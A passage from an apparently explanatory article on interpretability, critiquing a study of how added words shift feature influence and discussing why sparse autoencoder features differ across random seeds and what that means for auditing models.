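Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that an added word, especially a toxic one, diverts computation away from stable reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. They chose the variant features because their activation changed across these same prompts, so a large change in activation was guaranteed. They did not use influence to choose the features, and changes in influence differed much less between the groups. Over all the questions, influence changed by an average of 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. The percentages in the table also make the effects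 look larger than they are. For example, the 163% increase is a rise from 0.051 to 0.134, with an effect size of only 0.10. The falls in the core features were statistically significant only for insults and profanity.

Many of the newly active features represented the added word, such as "please" or "banana". A graph should gain such features when a word is added to the input. To test whether the explanation is unstable, researchers would have to exclude those features and look only at questions where the model's answer and confidence stayed the same. Shimgekar and colleagues average over all questions, including those where the added word changed the answer.

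### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a model's activity in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. Two autoencoders can divide the same activity differently and both be accurate, as postcodes and electoral districts do for a country. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support this view for the unstable features that share a region.

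Whether a feature needs to be unique depends on what the company uses it for. If the company wants the "duplicate payments" feature to flag messages for review, it can test the feature on new messages. For this use, it doesn't matter that another autoencoder would have divided payment problems differently. To find out whether the feature affects the label, the company can switch the feature off and run the model again.

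Claims that a feature is absent are harder to support. If auditors find no feature for a customer's ethnicity, an autoencoder trained with another seed might still contain one. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model to verify, for example, that it will never lie. Some well-described features appear under only one seed, which is evidence that this may not be possible.

Training several autoencoders reduces the risk of missing a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and built new autoencoders from those that recurred most often. The new autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as ordinary ones and depended less on the random seed. But an auditor searching for a rare feature should keep the whole pool, because selecting only the most stable features could discard it.
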